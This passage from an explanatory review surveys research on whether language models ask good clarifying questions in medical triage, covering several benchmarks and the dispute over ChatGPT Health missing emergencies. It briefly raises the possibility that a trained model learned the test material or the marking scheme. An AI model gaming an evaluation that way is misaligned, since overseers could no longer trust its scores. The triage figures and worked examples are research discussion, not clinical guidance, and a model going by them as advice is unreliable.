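MedClarify and the graph add a procedure around a language model. Developers can also train the model itself to ask better questions by rewarding questions that bring out missing facts.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) presents AskBench, a benchmark that turns existing test questions into conversations. A language model removes or blurs important details in a question and writes a checklist of what is missing. In one example, about a child with a swollen abdomen, the checklist includes the child's exact age, vital signs, diet and country of origin. The model under test can ask for these details before it answers, while another model plays the user and marks the result. The part of the benchmark on missing information has 400 questions, 100 of them from MedQA and the rest from tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

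The researchers used similar checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A question earned 0.8 points if it asked for some of the missing items and 1 point if it asked for all of them, but lost 0.8 if it asked for none. The model lost 2 points if it answered before the final turn. A final answer earned 1 point if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers given after obtaining every missing item |
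|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 33.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 61.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% |

Training clearly made the small model ask for more of the missing information. It is less clear how much of the accuracy gain came from asking, because the same training raised the model's score on complete MedQA questions, which have nothing missing, from 65.3% to 93.6%. The model may also have learned something about the test material or the marking. Gemini's result also shows that a strong model can often answer correctly without obtaining every missing detail, so many of those details did not determine the answer.

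The reward has drawbacks for triage. Asking about country of origin earns as much credit as asking about vital signs, and requesting everything at once earns the most, which could overwhelm a patient. As written, the formula also penalises any answer before the last turn, even when the important facts are already known. An assistant that has just learned about the sweating should tell the patient to call an ambulance instead of using up its remaining questions.

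VagueBench tests the same ability on everyday requests. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real queries to a commercial assistant and removed the user's purpose, and sometimes some of the details too. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points might become "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11% of these cases.

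That figure does not apply directly to health, where the models Hua and colleagues tested often asked relevant questions in their first replies. The consequences of a wrong guess also differ, since a user can easily ask for another version of a summary.

DialogGRPO, the training method that accompanies VagueBench, builds a tree of possible conversations in advance. At each point, a strong model proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. The method then rewards each question for the facts it immediately brings out and for the average quality of the final answers that can follow. The second reward can credit a question that is useful only in combination with a later one, like the pair in the jaw-pain calculation.

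| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the purpose was missing | Asked when purpose and details were missing | Asked when the request was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask more often, but it asked about complete requests roughly as often as incomplete ones. Training taught it to tell the two apart, at least on requests like these. Patients' messages may be harder to judge, because a message about jaw pain can look complete when it isn't, while "Help me work on this article" is plainly incomplete.

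### MAI-DxO and the case file

The best-known results for a system that chooses its own questions come from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. Microsoft described it in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents. One questions the patient, another orders tests, and a third challenges the others' conclusions before the group agrees on a diagnosis.

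The "patient" in these evaluations is a case file. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced the system, a language model called the Gatekeeper holds the file and reveals findings when the system asks. The system starts with a short description and decides at each step whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and it considers the estimated price of tests. This is closer to the value of information than MedClarify's score is, but the price of a test does not measure the harm of a missed emergency.

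The published study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department cases. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials but worked alone, whereas specialists or a team would normally handle such difficult cases.

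Much of this performance came from the underlying models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases at an estimated $8,400 each. Adding MAI-DxO raised accuracy by about four percentage points and reduced the cost by about $3,000. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more, raising its accuracy from 46.4% to almost 69%.

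Older, weaker models do not always gain more from MAI-DxO. With it, GPT-5.5's score on the difficult cases rose from 72% to almost 87%, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. On the emergency cases, which are more relevant to triage, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO, so the questioning procedure seems to have mattered little there.

A case file is easier to question than a real patient, who may get tired, misunderstand a question or leave the chat. Someone has already examined the person, noticed the relevant signs and recorded them in medical language. The file can also include blood results and scans. The simulated patients in the MedClarify test had similar advantages. In one published example, the system asked for the result of a specialised blood test during what was supposed to be an interview.

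Reliable answers may be the most important advantage, as the jaw-pain calculation shows. Suppose half the patients who should say yes to "Did it start with exertion or sweating?" say no, perhaps because they don't think of climbing the stairs as exertion. The probability of a heart attack after a no would be about 3%, instead of 1.1%. With a missed heart attack counted as 50 units of harm, this is above the 2% threshold, so the assistant should send the patient to hospital whatever the answer, and the question no longer has any value. Asking "What were you doing when it started?" might work better, because the patient could mention the stairs without having to decide whether they count as exertion.

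## Whether to answer, ask or hand over: tests of the decision itself

Before choosing a question for the 58-year-old, the assistant has to decide whether to ask one at all. Researchers have found that language models are surprisingly poor at making this decision.

### An option to ask that lowered accuracy

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions into conversations. The model under test started with a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a multiple-choice question about the case. A second model had the full record and answered the tested model's questions with facts from it. The cases came from MedQA and from CRAFT-MD, a set of 140 skin-disease cases.

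The models were Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are dated. Unless the instructions mentioned asking, these models always answered at once. When the researchers told them they could either ask or answer on each turn, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower than when they answered at once from the same opening facts. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the MedQA cases, for example, fell from 45.6% to 42.2%. However, GPT-4 did better with the option to ask on both sets of cases, and the larger Llama model did better with it on the skin cases.

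The chance to ask for more information could lower accuracy. In most cases, the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, many of its questions had no answer in the record, and it often repeated them, which filled the conversation with useless exchanges. It also used facts less well when they were scattered through a dialogue than when they were in a paragraph. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above answering at once. The questions had therefore brought out useful facts that the model had failed to use. Some of the unanswerable questions may also have been sensible ones that a real patient could have answered.

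Li and colleagues then had the model decide whether to ask or answer in a separate step. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and wrote down its reasons. It did this three times, and the system let it answer only if the average rating was high enough. Otherwise, it asked a question. This raised accuracy by 22.3% compared with simply giving the model the option to ask, and by 12.1% compared with answering at once. These are relative gains, equal to roughly nine and five percentage points for GPT-3.5. The improvement closed about half of the accuracy gap between having only the opening facts and having the complete case.

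The written reasons helped mainly by improving the questions. In one example, the model noted that the patient had not mentioned a history of liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. The researchers also tried asking every patient a fixed number of questions, and accuracy fell when that number was too high.

Newer models show the same contrast. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a limit of eight questions. On the skin cases, Qwen-3.5-27B was right 62.4% of the time when it just chose between asking and answering, and 88.1% of the time when it had to state its confidence and reach a cut-off. Gemma-4-31B rose from 80.7% to 89.8%. The gains on the MedQA cases were smaller, about five points for Qwen and four for Gemma.

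With the cut-off, Qwen wrote 2,214 tokens per skin case instead of 625. A search in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the decision program found a version that scored 88.3% with 789 tokens. These figures count text the model wrote, including its confidence ratings, so they don't show how many questions a patient would have to answer.

### A definition of enough information

A confidence rating is only the model's estimate of whether it has enough information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines sufficiency independently of the model. If the answer is the same in every possible situation that fits the known facts, no more information is needed. Otherwise, some facts are missing, and a set of unknown facts is sufficient if learning them would settle the answer whatever they turned out to be.

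In symbols, let Ω be the set of possible states that fit the known facts, and let *Y*(ω) be the answer in state ω. A set of unknown facts *S* is sufficient if, for every combination of values *s* that *S* could take:

*Y*(ω₁) = *Y*(ω₂) for all ω₁ and ω₂ in Ω in which *S* = *s*

The size of the smallest sufficient set is called *k*, and it measures how much is missing.

Their example is a guessing game. The hidden animal can swim, and it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, and no two of these facts will always do so, which makes *k* equal to 3. A lucky answer can end the game sooner, because an animal with gills must be the shark. The turtle takes all three answers. (The paper gives the penguin as the animal that needs all three, but feathers alone would identify it.)

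The same reasoning applies to the aching jaw. Suppose, for simplicity, that the patient needs an ambulance if the pain came with exertion or sweating, and a dentist otherwise. Then *k* is 2. An assistant can stop asking and choose the ambulance after one yes, but it needs two noes to choose the dentist.

In real cases, though, a patient can have a heart attack and truthfully answer no to both questions. Triage therefore needs the looser test used earlier, which is whether any further answer could move the probability of an emergency across the threshold for action.

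### Underestimating what is missing

Huang and colleagues used their definition to build MT-InfoSeek, a collection of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced.

In the logic puzzles, the models nearly always recognised that something was missing, judging only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles to be complete. But they tended to underestimate how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. Identifying the missing facts was harder still. No model chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three, and telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little. They could solve the puzzles once they had the missing values, so the difficulty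 was working out what to ask.

The models could then request facts over several turns and decide when to answer, but they often stopped before they had enough information. For 12 of 14 models, conversations with a poor first question but a good second one ended with sufficient information almost as often as those that started well, with a difference of no more than five percentage points. Models that took more turns tended to succeed more often, and this correlation rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three.

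Spreading the same number of questions over several turns often worked better than asking them all at once. This is another reason to doubt the AskBench reward, which gives most credit to a question that covers the whole checklist. However, on some of the mathematics problems, a limit of one question per turn made models give up and guess.

The medical part of MT-InfoSeek has 1,595 tasks based on 59 decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks. In a decision tree, as in NHS Pathways, each answer determines which question comes next. For pelvic pain, for example, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. The researchers withheld the last few facts on the path to a diagnosis, a treatment or a triage decision, and added irrelevant questions to those the model could ask.

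Models did better when they obtained more of the necessary facts, but those that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually had every fact. Models still made mistakes when the researchers gave them the decision trees word for word.

The evidence on underestimation comes from logic puzzles, and the researchers did not score sufficiency in the medical tasks. The results therefore don't show how often a model would stop too soon with a patient. The medical tasks also used a language model to answer the questions, and 7% of the 200 replies the researchers checked clearly did not match the question. Medicine could easily be harder than the puzzles, because a patient's message, unlike a puzzle, does not list all the facts that could matter.

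### Right answers from too few facts

Most tests of questioning report how often the final answer was right. This can overstate how well a model asks questions, because it can often guess the answer from very little information. Huang and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters only the opening information from the MediQ cases and did not let it ask questions. It was right in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the set, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the complete case.

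The answer options are part of the reason. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose correctly 36.7% of the time when it saw the question and its four options but nothing about the patient, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Suppose an assistant gathers enough facts in 40 of 100 cases and is right in 88% of those. In the other 60, it guesses from the opening message and is right 60% of the time. Its overall score of 71% looks respectable but doesn't show that it answered most patients without the facts it needed. The guesses will also tend to be right for people with common problems and wrong for people with rare and serious ones, whom triage is supposed to find.

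MT-InfoSeek deals with this by pairing the same opening information with each possible hidden answer. A triage version would send the short message about jaw pain twice, once from a patient with a bad tooth and once from a patient having a heart attack. An assistant that guesses from the message could get both right only by luck. For its structured problems, the benchmark also records whether the assistant gathered enough information, separately from whether its answer was correct.

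### Decide, ask or defer

An intake assistant may also be able to hand the case to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and deferring to a clinician. The models saw 50 synthetic cases, covering 49 conditions, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, for a total of 200 states. The instructions did not reveal how much evidence remained hidden.

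| Model | Gave a diagnosis | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. In the most common disagreement, which occurred in 45 states, Qwen asked a question while Gemini and GPT gave a diagnosis. The models still differed in 37 of the 50 complete cases, so more evidence did not bring agreement.

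Nobody can tell from these figures which model chose best, because the cases specify the correct diagnosis but not the correct action. The comparison is also uneven, since GPT ran with its reasoning switched off while the other two models ran on their providers' default settings. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of model can determine whether a patient gets an answer, a question or a referral.

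Qwen asked for more information in half of the complete cases, where it already had the full record. Gemini did so in 6% and GPT in 2%. Qwen's requests may have been reasonable, because a complete record in this dataset may still lack something a doctor would want to know. But a patient who has already told the assistant everything would find such questions tiresome, and an assistant that can't answer until the model stops requesting information might never answer.

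Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen chose facts better than chance. In the 105 states where it asked and something was still hidden, Qwen picked one question from a list and received the answer. For comparison, they revealed a randomly chosen fact instead. In both cases, Qwen then had to diagnose or defer.

| Qwen's next step | After a chosen fact | After a random fact | Difference in points (95% interval) |
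|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% | 10.5 (1.0 to 20.0) |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% | 5.7 (−2.9 to 14.3) |

The chosen facts led to 11 more diagnoses than the random facts, six right and five wrong. Choosing the fact had a clearer effect on whether Qwen gave a diagnosis than on whether it was right. Even the effect on giving a diagnosis is uncertain, because it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a second test. In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random fact was the one Qwen had chosen, which makes a difference harder to detect, but the pattern was similar without those pairs. The pattern also fits Ling's finding that requested facts could change a model's probabilities without bringing it much closer to the correct diagnosis.

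The last comparison was with plain abstention. Qwen saw the same 200 states but could only give a diagnosis or decline to.

| Outcome for Qwen | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 68.5% | 54.0% | −14.5 (−24.0 to −5.5) |
| Correct diagnosis | 52.5% | 39.0% | −13.5 (−21.5 to −6.0) |
| Wrong diagnosis | 16.0% | 15.0% | −1.0 (−7.5 to 4.5) |

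With the extra options, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. In the 50 complete cases, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, partly because Qwen often asked a question that had no answer and the test ended there. In the 150 incomplete cases, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28. That rise could be chance, but the option to ask did not make Qwen safer in these cases, and intake nearly always involves cases like them.

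Losing correct diagnoses would matter less in triage, where a deferral can be the right result for someone who needs a doctor. But the deferral has to include a timeframe, because "speak to a clinician" could mean an ambulance crew now or a GP next week. The test did not require the models to distinguish between the two.

### The effect of questions on the person who answers them

A clarifying question can also change how people treat the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this outside medicine, with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat and planning a trip to New York. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw a recommendation straight away. Each person judged three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement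 stated in the task.

People who had answered questions reviewed the recommendation for an average of 55.0 seconds, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others, and accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46%. Some of this was reasonable, because the recommendations now fitted their preferences. But acceptance of faulty recommendations rose from 39% to 52%, almost as much as acceptance of sound ones, which rose from 61% to 76%.

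The effect was strongest on topics the assistant had asked about. In one task, a new door lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that fit their preference but would take two weeks to arrive. When the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60% of the recommendations, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They were also less likely to point out the fault (23% compared with 37%).

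Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic can feel settled once the assistant has asked about it and visibly used the answer. Participants who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they did not report trusting the assistant more in general. The study could not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a recommendation tailored to the answer, though in practice the two occur together.

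If patients react in the same way, someone who has answered three questions about their teeth may be less inclined to object that the pain began on the stairs. But people might be more careful with real symptoms than with an imaginary door lock. Greater acceptance could sometimes help. In the Oxford trial, participants often left a chatbot's correct suggestions out of their final answers, and questions might have made them take those suggestions more seriously. The risk is that questions make bad advice more persuasive by about as much as good advice.

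### Four policies for the same 1,000 patients

A clarification policy has to balance errors against the patient's effort and the delay in an emergency. The invented jaw-pain figures can be used to compare four policies. Again, 50 of 1,000 people who send the short message are having a heart attack, and the assistant can ask the same two independent questions. For each question, 80% of those 50 people and 5% of the others answer yes. The assistant sends anyone who answers yes to either question to hospital.

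| Policy | Heart attacks missed | Needless trips to hospital | Questions asked in total | Questions before a heart-attack patient hears "go to hospital" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, and suggest a dentist | 50 | 0 | 0 | Never hears it |
| Never ask, and send everyone | 0 | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask both | 2 | 93 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Ask when less than 90% sure | 50 | 0 | 0 | Never hears it |
| Ask when less than 98% sure | 10 | 48 | 1,000 | 1 |
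| Ask until sufficient | 2 | 93 | About 1,910 | 1 for most, 2 for the rest |

An assistant that never asks questions burdens no one and causes no delay, but it must make one of the two errors very often. It suits messages like the complete version of the jaw-pain example, which already contain the decisive facts. The first reply should then tell the patient about the ambulance.

Always asking both questions avoids most errors of both kinds, but it delays everyone equally, including the person who has just confirmed that they were sweating. A longer fixed list adds to the delay, and Li and colleagues found that too many questions can also lower accuracy.

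The success of a rule to ask only when unsure depends entirely on its confidence cut-off. Before asking anything, the assistant is already 95% confident that the patient is not having a heart attack. With a cut-off of 90%, it asks nothing and misses all 50 heart attacks. A cut-off chosen for diagnostic accuracy can therefore be useless for triage, even though confidence cut-offs worked well on the exam cases. The model's confidence also has to match how often it is right. In Yang and Wu's results, Qwen asked about three times as often as GPT on the same evidence, which gives little reason to expect one setting to work for every model.

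In this example, asking until the information is sufficient means stopping at the first yes or after two noes. This makes the same errors as always asking both questions and saves fewer than 5% of the questions, because most people answer no to the first one. Its advantage is that 40 of the 50 people having a heart attack learn that they should go to hospital after one answer.

This matters more if people leave the chat. Suppose one person in 20 quits at each question instead of answering. About seven of the 50 would then miss the right advice if the assistant always asked both questions, and about five would if it stopped asking once it had enough information. Putting a warning in the same message as the first question would lower that number further.

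Asking until sufficient is the hardest policy to carry out, though it looks best in theory. The invented case has two known questions and a clear rule for stopping. With a real message, the assistant has to work out which facts could change the disposition, and the models in MT-InfoSeek tended to underestimate how many they needed. For common complaints, a developer could supply a list of these facts, as makers of symptom apps do, and leave the model to handle the wording and unexpected answers.

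The assistant also has to distinguish "no" from "not known". One triage program that Sviridov and colleagues produced by automated search gave the highest urgency to anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 90, but it treated a missing blood pressure as zero. So on two sets of written cases without structured vital signs, it classed all 93 patients as emergencies, including at least 15 who needed only self-care.

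## The dispute over ChatGPT Health: a triage test that forbade questions

In one of the most widely publicised triage tests of 2026, the prompt told ChatGPT Health, the health feature inside ChatGPT, to pick one of four levels of urgency rather than defer, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Researchers in Sydney then gave the same cases to other models and found under-triage of 17% or 50%, depending on the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

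### Sixty vignettes in 16 versions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and the researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added details such as blood results, pulse and examination findings. Three physicians used published guidelines to choose the right level of care for each of the 60 versions: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the versions, the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels.

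The researchers ran every vignette in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, although the test was too small to rule out a sizeable one. Remarks playing down the symptoms did have an effect in vignettes where the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency. The recommendation differed from the usual one in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. The practical harm was small, because only 21 of these 40 differing recommendations were for less urgent care, and only three of all 480 responses to these vignettes recommended less urgent care than the physicians would accept.

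### Where the 51.6% comes from

The emergency department was the only acceptable answer for just four vignettes. They described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), each with and without measurements. Each vignette had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care in 33 of the 64 responses.

Of the 33 responses that did not send an emergency patient to the emergency department, 28 were for asthma. ChatGPT Health sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it failed to tell such patients to go to hospital.

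In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that the study had tested too few emergencies to support its main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across these four and the two original emergencies, it failed in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%.

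Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because each figure depends on which conditions the researchers included. The 16 versions don't solve this problem because, as the reviewer pointed out, changing details that barely affect the answer does not create many new tests. The 64 responses are good evidence about two conditions but weak evidence about others.

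The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. The version with measurements also included low oxygen, a weak outward breath and raised carbon dioxide, which together the researchers took as a sign that breathing might soon fail. ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned the danger, but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

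### The effect of leaving out measurements

Comparing the two forms of each vignette shows what happened when ChatGPT Health had only symptoms and history. These are the results for the 30 vignettes with a single acceptable answer:

| Right disposition | Correct with measurements | Correct with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 96.9% | 89.1% |
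| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 43.8% | 53.1% |

When given no measurements, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor to nearly everyone who could have stayed at home. Some of this caution seems reasonable. One of these patients was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and many clinicians would want to see such a patient if they had no test results.

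The physicians gave the same answer without the measurements, which is hard to justify if the measurements were part of their reason for it. The asthma case without measurements may not have a single right answer by the standard Ilicki and colleagues used to exclude ambiguous vignettes.

The emergency row shows the opposite pattern. ChatGPT Health missed the ketoacidosis in five of 16 responses when it had the blood results, but in none when it had only the symptoms. Several of its explanations cited normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring, so the extra data may have contributed to the misses.

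### A crisis banner that appeared unpredictably

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that directs users to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, for a total of 14 vignettes. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, all from four of the vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 versions without measurements and in none of the 16 that included normal laboratory results. Those results were irrelevant, since normal blood tests do not mean that a suicidal person is safe.

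In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior researcher Girish Nadkarni says the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support "inconsistent" better than "inverted". The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had thought of a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. One scenario produced 23 of those 25. The banner was still missing from about four-fifths of these responses, which is a serious failure even if it is no worse for the patients at highest risk.

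### OpenAI's reply and the wording of the prompt

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company says that it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. Mount Sinai said in its announcement that about 40 million people used the tool every day, but Medical Economics and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) give that figure for ChatGPT as a whole.

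The prompt was unlike an ordinary conversation. It required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, a short explanation and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting its replies into the four levels afterwards. The researchers kept the letter answers because they make scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that open-ended advice might be more hedged. They also argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound on the error rate, because real patients give less complete information than a vignette does.

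The Oxford trial supports part of that argument, because many participants left out important symptoms. But a chatbot can ask a real patient for the missing facts, and in the ketoacidosis case ChatGPT Health did better with less information. The results therefore don't establish a lower bound.

OpenAI's reply also has a weakness. The asthma vignette with measurements already included the oxygen level, the strength of the patient's breath and the carbon dioxide reading, so it is unclear what a follow-up question would have added. ChatGPT Health still chose the emergency department in only three of 16 responses. If the prompt was at fault, the requirement to answer with a letter is a more likely cause than the ban on questions.

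### Two replications with different results

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the prompt mattered. In their first version, released in March 2026, they reported one study and attributed triage failures to the format rather than the models' capability. The current version adds a second study with less favourable results, and they no longer claim that natural conversation generally fixes these failures.

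For the original study, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the scenarios presented both with the restrictive prompt and as ordinary patient messages with no required format. Accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictive prompt and 70.1% with the ordinary messages.

An experiment on one asthma case produced a much larger difference. The researchers kept the medical content fixed and asked each model for 25 answers as a letter and 25 in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of its letter answers, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In a smaller test, adding the ban on clarifying questions to a prompt that already demanded a letter made little difference.

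This asthma result shows that requiring a model to answer with a letter can produce a failure that doesn't appear when the same model answers in prose. The wider comparison is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. For example, only the restricted prompts included extra instructions about the assistant's role.

The second study used the 60 original vignettes, in the version with a white man, no barrier to care and nobody playing down the symptoms. Six models answered each vignette in its original wording and in a patient's everyday language. An independent physician checked that the rewrites preserved the facts and the urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that did not. The table shows how often the models chose an acceptable disposition:

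| Wording of the case | Letter answer | Free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's language | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Free-text replies no longer had an advantage. They made no clear difference with the original wording and lowered the score by almost six points with the patient's language. The models did best when they read patient language and replied with a single letter, so patient language alone did not cause the drop.

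In Ramaswamy and colleagues' data, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 vignettes, close to the 81.8% that the other models scored with the same prompt. Its overall performance was therefore ordinary for early 2026, and the dispute is mainly about the emergencies.

The direction of the format effect also varies between models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the vignettes to three small open-weight models. Free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points in Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 points in the larger Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy also fell by 6.7 points in Qwen3-8B, though that difference could be due to chance.

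They then examined the numbers the models compute internally while reading a case. A simple classifier could use these numbers to separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whether or not the prompt demanded a letter. The information was harder to recover at the point where the model chose its letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model turns a case into an answer more than how it reads the case. The researchers could not rule out other internal differences, and the models they studied are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT.

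The effect can go either way, so nobody can correct the 51.6% by adding or subtracting a standard amount. A letter can change the score, but that does not show that ChatGPT Health would have done better without one.

### The same four emergencies in different formats

The next table shows how often each system sent the patient to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health answered all 16 versions of each vignette, while each of the six other models answered one version twice. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

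| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's language and free text | Six models, patient's language and a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
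| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The answers behind the 50% in free text were less alarming than that figure, which appears to confirm the original result. Every answer counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically said the symptoms fitted the condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketones (the acids that build up) immediately. They also told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. For asthma without measurements, they recommended urgent care or an emergency department within hours.

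The scale had no level for "today". The two language models that sorted the answers had instructions to judge the main recommendation and ignore any backup advice, so they put same-day care under "within 24 to 48 hours". A model that had to choose a letter for the ketoacidosis case might reasonably have picked the emergency department because two days was too long to wait. Its letter and prose could reflect the same view of urgency, even though they received different scores.

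That explanation is plausible but unproven. The models produced a new answer for each format, so requiring a letter may have changed the advice as well as the scoring. The explanation also doesn't account for the asthma case without measurements, where most of the letter answers were too low too.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' answer for asthma may be too strict. A physician on their team, who did not know how the language models had sorted the answers, reviewed a sample and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The same physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers from a range of cases as safe. This was one physician's opinion of a small sample chosen to include difficult cases. According to Medical Economics, Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the patient in the asthma example to the emergency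 room.

The asthma case with measurements is the strongest evidence that format alone does not explain the results. Given the same prompt, the other models recommended the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of 16 responses. The researchers recorded its underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than the leading models of the time. The difference may have come from that model or from how OpenAI had set it up.

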